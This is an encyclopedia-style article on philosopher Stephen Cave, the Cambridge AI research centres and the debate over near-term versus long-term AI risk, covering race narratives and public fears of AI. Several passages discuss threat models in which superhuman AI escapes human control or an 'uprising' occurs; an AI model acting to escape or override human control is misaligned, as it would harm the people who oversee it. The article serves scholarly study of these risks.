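# Stephen Cave and the effort to connect near-term AI ethics with long-term AI risk

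## Stephen Cave, his Cambridge centres and the two camps in AI ethics

Stephen Cave is a British philosopher at the University of Cambridge who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and about death and the wish to escape it. He is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies the impact of AI, and co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), which includes CFI. In a 2019 paper, he and his Cambridge colleague Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that work on AI's present harms and work on its possible long-term dangers should not be split into separate camps. He also helped to start the academic study of AI narratives, meaning portrayals of intelligent machines in anything from films to company statements.

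The 2019 paper responded to a dispute over near-term and long-term concerns about AI that had been running for several years. Near-term concerns are harms that exist or are imminent, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. Long-term concerns are less certain dangers from much more capable future AI, such as loss of human control. The gravest of these are called existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

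### Diplomat and philosopher of death

Cave took a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge and then spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's profile *Stephen Cave*. He later returned to writing and academia, and now holds a research post equivalent to a full professorship. His publications cover life extension and mortality, as well as AI and robots, the subject of the co-edited volumes *AI Narratives* (2020), *Imagining AI* (2023) and *Feminist AI* (2023).

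The best known of the second group is *Immortality* (2012), in which Cave argues, according to Reason's review *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?*, that civilization is largely a side effect of people's attempts to live forever. People can work out that they will die, but they cannot imagine not existing, because imagining anything takes a conscious mind. Death therefore seems both inevitable and impossible, which Cave calls the Mortality Paradox. Scientific American's *Climbing Mount Immortality* sets out the four stories he thinks people tell to resolve it. In the simplest, "staying alive", people hope to put off bodily death indefinitely. In "resurrection", the body dies and later rises again. Believers in a "soul" expect an immaterial part of a person to survive, and those who believe in none of this can still hope for "legacy", living on through children, works or fame. Cave told Five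 Books that every culture's account of why death is not the end draws on at least one of the four. He does not want to live forever himself, and argued against it in a 2023 book-length debate with the American philosopher John Martin Fischer.

### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, called the two sides of the dispute over AI "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI later on. Baum based this description on reading, watching and talking to both factions, not on a survey, and he grants that some experts accepted both claims.

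The split is older than the dispute of the 2010s. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to systems for particular tasks, and talk of thinking machines became somewhat embarrassing. Baum names two developments that revived it. "Deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to produce striking results, which made present-day AI more important and dramatic forecasts more plausible. And in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a sober book about machines much cleverer than people, which won the futurists serious attention and provoked a backlash.

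Some futurists were AI researchers who wanted to build a general intelligence, one able to think across many domains. The futurists who worried about existential risk mostly did so because of an ethical argument, which Baum outlines. If all lives have equal value, future lives count as much as present ones, and there could be vastly more people in the future than there are now. Events that might change the whole course of human history therefore matter most, and advanced AI might be one of them. The probability need not be high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain loss of eight million, even without counting the generations that would never be born. Stephen Hawking voiced the fear publicly in December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Business Insider's *Cambridge University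 is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* repeated the remark in its report on CFI.

This kind of argument gives little weight to present injustices. Baum's example is software that rated criminal defendants in the United States and, according to its critics, led to harsher sentences for black Americans. A futurist can accept that this matters to the people it hurts and still argue that its effects may fade, while the effects of losing control of a superhuman machine would not. Baum notes the irony that belief in the equal worth of persons underlies both the objection to racial bias and the decision to work on something else.

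Baum chooses Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, to represent the presentists. In *The New York Times* in 2016, Crawford called worry about superhuman machines "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to discrimination that programmers were building into systems at work, at home and in the courts. This is the distraction claim, that attention to long-term AI danger takes attention away from present harms. Other presentists worked on military robots, the safety of self-driving cars and medical software, or unemployment.

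Baum also puts a different complaint under the same heading. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", because he thought the future was too uncertain to think about usefully. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention; the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could. Researchers also feared for their respectability and remembered earlier cycles of hype and collapse. These concerns have little to do with justice, and many of the presentists in Baum's account did not work on social questions and thought of them as somebody else's job.

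The word "presentist" therefore covers two objections, and one could be right even if the other is wrong. Ng's is about knowledge, and it weakens as advanced systems arrive and people can study them. Crawford's is about limited attention, and it depends on whether anyone in fact neglected discrimination because of superintelligence. In the passage Baum quotes, Crawford's evidence is that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. That doesn't show that near-term concerns lost attention as a result. Baum's own material suggests that officials were rather receptive to them, since many speakers at a series of events the White House sponsored in 2016 urged a focus on short-term problems over long-term ones.

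Baum's remedy was to redraw the line. On one side would stand "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and on the other "societalists", who develop it for the good of society, whichever decade they worry about. He thought societalists of both kinds could work together in three ways:

- **Norms.** If AI researchers come to expect one another to care about the effects of their work, the habit may last until today's long-term problems are current ones.
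- **Technical research.** Some safety problems arise in weak and strong systems alike. Baum's example is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harms, which people in both factions praised.
- **Policy.** Governments that hire AI experts and set up institutions for present problems will have them when harder ones come.

This is sensible, but it somewhat favours the long-term side. Baum advises putting near-term issues first largely because it is easier to win support for them, and he expects some of the people they attract to take up the ethical argument about future generations later. A presentist might reasonably object to having near-term work used to recruit people for long-term causes. Cooperation also does not settle how to divide money that cannot go to both, which Baum leaves to ordinary ethical and political debate.

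### From CSER to CFI

At Cambridge, the long-term side came first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats to human survival, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early funder. ÓhÉigeartaigh, whose doctorate is in genome evolution, was CSER's founding executive director. He led its establishment from 2013 to 2015 and its major research projects until 2020, and returned as acting director from 2021 to 2023, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*.

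CFI grew out of CSER. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits the proposal to CSER and to CRASSH, the university's research centre for the humanities and social sciences. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, granted £10 million over ten years. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, announced the leaders: the philosopher Huw Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Several of them also appear in Baum. Russell defended long-term concerns against Etzioni the following year, and Baum remarks that the futurist faction attracts philosophers, giving Bostrom and Price as his two examples.

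The announcement accordingly put the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at the core of the new centre, but gave it a broader remit than CSER's, including "some near-term challenges such as lethal autonomous weapons". By the time CFI opened, on 19 October 2016, the emphasis had moved towards the near term. The University of Cambridge (2016) presented it as the first centre to examine both the risks and the benefits of AI, in the short and long term. The first projects it listed were on rules for autonomous weapons, responsible innovation, algorithms whose workings people can inspect, and AI's possible effects on democracy. Most presentists would have been happy to work on any of these. The long-term interest remained, though. Hawking spoke at the launch, and the ten projects Price described in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* included aligning AI reliably with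 human values, as well as fairness in machine learning and the study of narratives.

ÓhÉigeartaigh had written that the first priority was to hire a "world-class Executive Director", and Cave took the job. He had trained as a philosopher and knew how government works, which presumably helped at a centre meant to bring philosophers, engineers and policy-makers together. At CFI he came to oversee five research programmes on AI "in the short and long term", in the words of XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*. When he and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 for joining the two concerns, they were also describing the kind of institution they already ran, which gave them both practical knowledge of the problem and a stake in the answer.

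### One institute, three centres

On 21 November 2023 Cambridge brought CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) into a single Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), with Cave as director. CHIA's researchers build AI systems; one doctoral student there was refining software that lets people with motor disabilities type with their eyes. *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the University of Cambridge article that introduced ITH, gives a fair idea of the range of the centres' work. At CFI, academics were studying discrimination and theories of mind. Dorian Peters, an associate director there, was turning such ideas into practical design, such as how a product should ask people for their data. CSER's director at the time, the historian Matthew Connelly, worried most about nuclear war. Peters said that academia can be tribal but that CFI was not. Her comment about her own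 centre in a launch-day article is weak evidence about the camps at large, though it does describe ITH's purpose.

The most direct joint effort between CSER and CFI is AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme they run together and ÓhÉigeartaigh directs. CSaP describes its subject as the global risks and governance of advanced AI. Judging by that description, the programme is closer to long-term concerns than to Crawford's, although it involves both centres.

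In 2026 Cave shares the direction of ITH with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing who also directs CHIA. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page lists Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI, Cave as its academic director and Sonja Amadae as director of CSER. ÓhÉigeartaigh has moved to CFI and is now an associate director there. Adams founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on inclusive and equitable uses of AI. ITH announced that she was taking over at CFI while Cave serves as co-director of ITH. The University of Cambridge advertised the CFI post in *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* at three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026. If Adams holds it on those terms, it comes up for renewal within weeks.

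CFI's original money should have run out at about the same time, since October 2026 was ten years after the launch. In 2015, ÓhÉigeartaigh had hoped to add longer-lasting funding to the Leverhulme grant. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page for the centre, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, lists no successor grant on that scale, and the university is using the page to seek donors and company partners. The page also no longer lists Oxford as a partner university, only Imperial and Berkeley.

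Cambridge has meanwhile built a teaching department of sorts. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* (2024) advertised a permanent job at CFI that involved teaching on two master's courses and, ideally, raising outside money for research. Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology of moral decisions, now holds a CFI assistant professorship in the social science of AI, and Peters holds another in ethical design. CSER has also moved into teaching, but with less job security. In late 2024 it sought a director for one year, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* made a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's course in global risk. ITH now spends about £6 million a year across its three centres, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). The Leverhulme grant, averaged over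 its ten years, would cover a sixth of that.

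## The 2019 argument for connecting near-term and long-term work

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) published a two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, in the first issue of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The journal had invited them to write it, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their thirteen references come from both sides of the dispute and include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2016 AI Now Institute report on AI's near-term social and economic effects, and Baum's paper on the two factions.

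Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that the problems of the near-term and long-term communities are connected in many ways, contrary to a common impression that they are unrelated. They conclude that people who work on one set of problems have good reason to take work on the other seriously.

Long-term researchers should look at the present because the research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could greatly affect what happens much later. Near-term researchers could use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency plans.

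The argument seems stronger for long-term researchers. If today's laws will shape how governments treat far more capable systems, anyone who cares only about those systems has to care about today's laws. Near-term researchers seem to gain mainly useful tools, such as forecasting. A lawyer can win a case against a biased hiring program without any view about superintelligence, but a regulator writing rules meant to last twenty years probably needs forecasts. The argument is easy to agree with because people in both communities could accept it without changing their minds about which problems matter most.

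### How talk of a race could start one

A year earlier, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had written about a case where the connection is unusually direct. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), joint winner of the best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society, deals with the present-day habit of describing AI development as a race. Some of the habit's possible effects are long-term. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the race was not only rhetoric, and they describe companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China announcing that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

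In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, ÓhÉigeartaigh sketched why talk would matter even if real competition exists anyway, noting that "beliefs matter". AI at the time involved many different competitions, with leaders that kept changing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, was still speculative. But at some point AGI might come to seem imminent, and people might believe that nobody could ever catch up with whoever built it first. The contest would then have room for only one winner instead of many.

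An example with invented numbers shows how a belief could have this effect. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both test their systems properly, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. A developer that skips the tests is sure to beat one that doesn't, but runs a 60 per cent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. Skipping alone is therefore worth 40, so a developer that trusts its rival to test will test too. If both skip, each has an even chance at a prize that survives only 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 20, while a developer that tests against a rival that skips gets nothing. On these numbers, a developer does better to skip the tests once it thinks the chance that its rival is skipping them is above one in three. Hearing often enough that the other is racing could therefore lead both to skip the tests, even if neither wants a race.

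If the risk of disaster in this example falls to 40 per cent, however, each developer does better by skipping safety precautions whatever its rival does, so both race even if nobody has ever mentioned racing. Calmer language would not help then, and the developers would need an enforceable rule. It is hard to say which case is closer to the truth. Data on the AI race is not easy to get, which is why *To regulate or not* (2019) studies it with theoretical models.

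Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also took part in a workshop on the subject. The write-up by Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, lists two pitfalls of a race: developers may neglect safety procedures or agreements to deploy their systems sooner, and most people may not share in the benefits.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that starts a race may lose it, and that nothing guarantees the United States would win. During the race, fear of a sudden shift in power could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis, or tempt them to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to machines. A winner that had spent less time on safety might also lose control of its own system, leaving the AI dominant instead of any country.

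### The race story since 2018

ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025, when many American officials and companies were describing a race to AGI with China as fact. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on China's AI strategy, argued that China did not appear to be racing. They wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that the government wanted AI mainly for economic development and focused on getting businesses to adopt it. They saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI. They also wrote that American companies were racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation at home.

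In April 2026 ÓhÉigeartaigh followed this with a paper on how technology companies had promoted the story, written with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. One of the co-authors drew on it for a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American fears date from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in public money; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release warned that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for looser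 copyright rules, among other things.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a bargain in which officials and companies present risks to privacy and security as temporary and worth accepting for a lasting lead.

Talk of a race has become a regular argument against safety rules, much as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared. It has also made collaboration harder. *Transformer* reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

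There is less evidence that talk has produced the race itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could come true. But despite the rhetoric, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way when they wrote *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does cautiously mention exploring paths to general AI. So nearly ten years of race talk in Washington had not visibly drawn the Chinese government into a race, and American companies had commercial reasons to compete even without such talk.

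People who favour racing have a serious reply. Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. If China's leaders will join the race anyway once AGI looks close, an American slowdown gives up a lead and gains nothing. A Lawfare article against the race framing accepts that American superiority has some value, but holds that the government must still weigh costs and benefits as it does with other technologies. The disagreement is largely about how Beijing would respond to American restraint. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke think there is a strong appetite for cooperation, and the United States has done little to find out.

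According to Transformer, the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China came partly from a belief that AGI would give the first country to build it irreversible dominance. One of the people who helped establish them had researched existential risk at Oxford. Forecasts can help people who make policy for the present, as the 2019 comment suggests, but, awkwardly for long-term researchers, they can also alarm a government into the contest ÓhÉigeartaigh was warning about.

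### Four questions under two labels

Some of the most useful criticism came from Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the two labels merge four separate questions, and that people who rely on the labels misunderstand one another. They find the same problem in the 2019 comment, where Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh describe near-term challenges as immediate, which is about time, but also as having "fairly clear players and parameters", which is about how well people understand them.

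Biased algorithms, the standard near-term example, come out differently on each of the four questions.

| Dimension | Question | Biased algorithms | Loss of control of superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | Already in use | Well beyond present systems |
| Impacts | How far into the future do the effects reach? | From today to, possibly, several generations | Permanently |
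| Certainty | How well do people understand the problem? | Well for discrimination now, poorly for its lasting effects | Poorly |
| Extremity | How large is the harm? | Limited in one decision, perhaps very large in total | Possibly everyone |

The second row matters most for the argument about connections. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that present-day algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes one way this could happen, in which bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies together entrench discrimination and lock in much greater inequality. Futurists who set bias aside because they expect its effects to fade may therefore be wrong.

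Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers had neglected the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI because these interest neither people who study only today's harms nor people who study only superintelligence. Introducing the two camps to each other would not fill that gap. The analysis is rather favorable to CFI, since Prunkl and Whittlestone place its work across a much wider range of capabilities and time spans than AI Now's.

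As an example of a misunderstanding, Prunkl and Whittlestone cite Etzioni's exchange with Russell and Dafoe over how soon superhuman AI might come, since Bostrom's case had never depended on its coming soon. They suggest the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anybody could usefully work on it yet.

Events since 2020 have made their distinctions more useful. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many people now expect AGI within ten years. If these forecasts are right, "long-term" concerns about very advanced AI are no longer about the distant future.

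Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that clearer questions do not remove every dispute. Someone who believes that society should help its worst-off members first will probably work on fairness whatever the odds of catastrophe, but someone who thinks we owe as much to future people as to those now alive may not.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Perhaps people who disagree at that level can cooperate without settling the matter. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) take up the 2019 comment's call and borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and leave aside their disagreement about why. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the underlying dispute shows no sign of ending and a practical problem is urgent. The most famous precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

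One of the paper's examples is policy on AI that subtly influences what people see and believe. Researchers with near-term concerns object to companies collecting personal data and using it to steer behaviour, while those with long-term concerns fear "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to fix its own values in place for the whole future. Even if they disagree about which danger is more real, both could support a law that makes the operators of such systems disclose what they do and answer for it.

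People with different concerns about AI already oppose portraying its development as a race. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that the perception of a race would push countries into deploying unsafe systems, and added that nobody needed to fear a robot uprising. Rendall and colleagues, who fear something close to such an uprising, take much the same view of race talk. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays against the same framing, by contributors from diplomacy, civil rights, economics and national security.

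Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. Because nobody has worked out the reasons behind the agreement, nobody knows when it will stop holding. Supporters of the law on persuasion might disagree as soon as a government wanted an exemption to monitor for dangerous AI projects. An early agreement may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits no one to anything. Stix and Maas recommend tying any agreement to something as definite as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

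The 2019 paper's historical evidence is weaker than its central idea. It credits united experts with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and biologists with setting shared standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. It also suggests that nanotechnology researchers may have lost influence after a public quarrel in 2003. But in the two successes, experts united over a danger that most of them recognised. The AI camps disagree about which danger deserves attention, which makes them harder to unite.

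### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

The dispute became much more heated in 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute warned of AI that not even its makers could control, and soon afterwards a statement from the Center for AI Safety put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers who study present harms were furious. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) see some merit in the search for common ground that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had begun, but think the debate also needs the ordinary methods of risk management.

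Risk managers define a risk by its probability and its consequences, and often plot the two against each other. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate runaway AI as low probability and very high impact, and bias as extremely high probability and lower impact. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it, choosing separately for each risk. Sætra and Danaher compare AI with a chemicals company that must prevent spills this year and also replace a business model that depends on carbon. Competent executives would plan for both without accusing each other of creating a distraction.

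The comparison works only for people who agree to judge risks this way, and Sætra and Danaher know that some critics don't. These critics object to the politics of raising a risk at all. They ask who gains when people discuss extinction, and whose problems are then overlooked. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement regulatory interference. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. People who hold that view will not fill in a chart to compare risks. Sætra and Danaher admit that even the kind of truce of convenience that Stix and Maas propose may have only a slim chance.

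It is still useful to separate the question of who benefits from a claim from the question of whether it is true. *Transformer* shows that companies gained contracts and arguments against regulation from the claim that China was racing to AGI, but this doesn't settle whether China was. Judging that requires evidence about what Chinese officials say and fund, of the kind ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke offer. Similarly, an AI company may have selfish reasons for warning of extinction, but the warning may still be correct.

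### Dividing limited money and attention

Sætra and Danaher also quote the researcher Mark Riedl, who pointed out that money and attention for research are limited. The 2019 argument does not resolve this problem. Suppose a foundation can pay either for audits of welfare software or for research on controlling superhuman AI. The connections between the subjects are a reason to look for projects that serve both, and for each team to read the other's work, but they don't settle how the foundation should spend the rest of its money.

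AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It complains that superintelligence has become a more urgent question than democratic governance or the environment. Like the millions that Crawford pointed to, the figure alone does not show that present harms received less attention as a result. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether attention to one kind of danger reduces attention to the other.

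Even a clear answer would not settle the division. Multiplying probability by impact gives people the same ranking only if they agree on the probabilities and on how to count future lives, and Baum's two factions disagreed on both. Risk managers also estimate how much they could improve their control of each risk. A foundation would need that estimate for both the audits and the alignment research, and the two estimates could differ greatly even though the problems are closely connected.

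## How stories about AI shape fears, research and regulation

Cave was studying other stories people tell about AI before he published on the race with China. In May 2017 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held the first workshop of their AI Narratives project. People had imagined intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years before anyone could build one, so AI arrives "pre-loaded with meaning", as CFI puts it. The organisers wanted to know how that meaning affects the technology.

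Over the following year, four workshops in Cambridge and London brought together more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, journalists and politicians. They discussed which stories were most common, how people had talked about earlier technologies, and what scientists and journalists might do differently. Cave's colleagues on the project included Kanta Dihal, a researcher at CFI who later wrote several papers with him.

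### From films to research budgets

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the project's report from December 2018, describes how stories about AI can affect public confidence, regulation and research funding. Most people know little about how AI works, so their expectations come from the applications they use and the stories they hear. In the English-speaking West, those stories tend to feature humanoid machines and either wonderful or terrible endings. When people expect too much, companies and researchers may overpromise, and confidence collapses once the technology disappoints. When people fear the wrong things, they may turn down systems that would help them. Officials respond to popular stories because they or their voters believe them. They may then neglect a field that needs rules, or stifle a useful one to prevent a danger that never arises. Research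 money can also go to the fields that stories have made prominent, at the expense of others.

Some evidence supports the early steps. In 2016 and 2017 the Royal Society brought AI researchers together with representative groups of the public and found that few people knew much about the technology. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles showed that films about AI repeatedly deal with control and its loss, a theme that also came up in the public discussions.

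The evidence for the later steps, from public opinion to laws and budgets, is mostly what people said at the workshops. The Royal Society says the report is not a systematic review and lists research still to be done, including a comparison of press coverage with opinion and policy in different countries, and a large survey of whether science fiction influences AI researchers' careers and choice of topic. There is better evidence that the race story influenced policy, but companies told it directly to officials, whereas the Royal Society describes stories affecting policy through public opinion.

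Film-makers also have reasons unrelated to AI for preferring stories about disaster. Stories need conflict, so a perfect world is dull to watch, and studios like to fund films that resemble earlier successes. The number of films about robot uprisings is therefore no guide to how likely one is.

The Royal Society warned that too much attention to implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased or inaccurate decisions and threats to privacy. It raised this version of the distraction claim as a possibility and did not measure the effect. The warning also depends on knowing which fears are false, which in 2018 partly meant assuming that human-like AI was decades or centuries away. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that frightening stories are still worth telling, because fiction lets the public examine a fear and dismiss it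 if it is unfounded, but can also lead people to take seriously a fear that only sounded far-fetched. The Royal Society thought that trying to control public narratives was neither possible nor desirable.

### Nuclear power, modified crops and climate change

At the second workshop, scientists and others who had been through earlier disputes described their experiences. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who headed the US atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and people still cited the promise as an example of hype decades later. Pictures of mushroom clouds made many people afraid of nuclear technology as a whole. Some participants thought this fear had done some good, because it encouraged the nuclear industry to build safety into its working culture. The Royal Society concluded that even extreme fear can help if it makes researchers and regulators consider safety early.

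A story that misleads the public by exaggerating fears might still make engineers more careful, which complicates the warning about such stories. But the nuclear industry also had real accidents, at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the workshop participants could not separate the effects of the accidents from those of the stories.

Supporters of genetically modified crops promised rice enriched with vitamin A and plants that could survive drought. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would benefit, and the argument spread to globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. The Royal Society draws the lesson that a technology can become a focus for wider grievances, which draws debate away from its actual risks and benefits. This is a little unfair to the opponents, because if a few companies control a technology, that control is one of its effects. Many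 people also worry about a few companies controlling AI.

The difficulty with climate change was often that people didn't feel involved. The effects would unfold over decades and seemed remote from daily life, and words such as "uncertainty" meant something different to scientists than to everyone else. This is probably the most relevant of the cases for people with long-term concerns about AI, and it is discouraging because it suggests that a well-supported warning about the future can still fail to motivate people.

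All three subjects were famous controversies. The workshop didn't compare them with technologies that people adopted without much controversy, so it could not show how much difference the stories made.

### Hopes that contain their own fears

According to a story that circulated after Descartes died, he had a clockwork copy made of his daughter Francine, who had died of scarlet fever at five, and took it on a voyage to Sweden. When suspicious sailors opened its casket, the mechanical child sat up, and they threw it into the sea. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, doubt that this happened but see a very old pattern in the story. People build lifelike machines to overcome a natural limit, in this case death, and others find the result horrifying.

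The next year they sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs. Immortality is the hope that AI will let people live far longer, much like the "staying alive" story in Cave's book on death. It is paired with inhumanity, the fear that someone who pursues an ever longer life will end up more machine than person. Ease is the hope of freedom from unwanted work, and obsolescence is the fear that nobody will need human workers. Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires, for instance as a perfect friend, and alienation is the fear that people will prefer machines to one another. Dominance is the hope of power over others through better weapons and defences, and uprising is the fear that this power will turn on its owners.

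Cave and Dihal argue that whatever would fulfil each hope for AI also makes the corresponding fear possible. A machine that could do everything people want would need intelligence and the ability to act on its own. Dihal says in a Cambridge lecture that these qualities would also let it choose not to fulfil people's hopes. Cave and Dihal describe a conflicted wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

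This explains the fear of uprising better than it explains the other fears. Software can replace an accountant without disobeying anyone. It does what the employer bought it for, which brings the employer ease but makes the accountant obsolete. An artificial friend can likewise isolate people by being very good company. Both harms are possible with fairly ordinary AI, while an uprising would take machines with far more ability and independence, so the framework covers both near-term and long-term concerns. Control matters in all these cases, but the accountant has lost it to an employer, while in an uprising everyone would lose it to the machines.

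### What the British public made of the eight stories

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK to find out how far the public shared these hopes and fears, and published the results in 2019 as *Scary Robots*. Kate Coughlan worked at the BBC, whose online research panel supplied the respondents, and the team weighted the answers to match the national population. Anyone who had never heard of AI skipped the remaining questions. The others read a one-sentence version of each story and rated it twice from 1 to 10, first from concerned to excited and then from unlikely to likely. The percentages for these ratings count only people who chose 1 to 3 or 8 to 10.

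| Story | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
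| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern, and each excited less than a third of respondents. More respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising likely to come true than unlikely, but fewer than half rated any one of them likely, although Cave and colleagues write that "most" did. For uprising, 30 per cent chose likely and 16 per cent unlikely, while more than half were in the middle of the scale or gave no answer.

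The wording of the questions also makes the answers harder to interpret. The sentence for uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention a revolt. Someone could think that likely and still expect the computers to obey people. The sentence for obsolescence referred to machines replacing people in relationships and socialising as well as in jobs, so it overlapped with alienation. Cave and colleagues acknowledge this as an oversight. Each of the two stories worried 51 per cent of respondents, but the results can't show how much of the worry about obsolescence was about work.

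Cave and colleagues found some support for the idea that each hope contains a fear. They had expected people to see the perfect friend as wholly positive, but nearly three times as many were concerned as were excited. Respondents may have associated such a friend with loneliness, and some wrote that they were anxious about machines replacing people. Cave and colleagues also give a simpler possible explanation for the similar reaction to dominance, which is that powerful new weapons make people anxious whichever country owns them.

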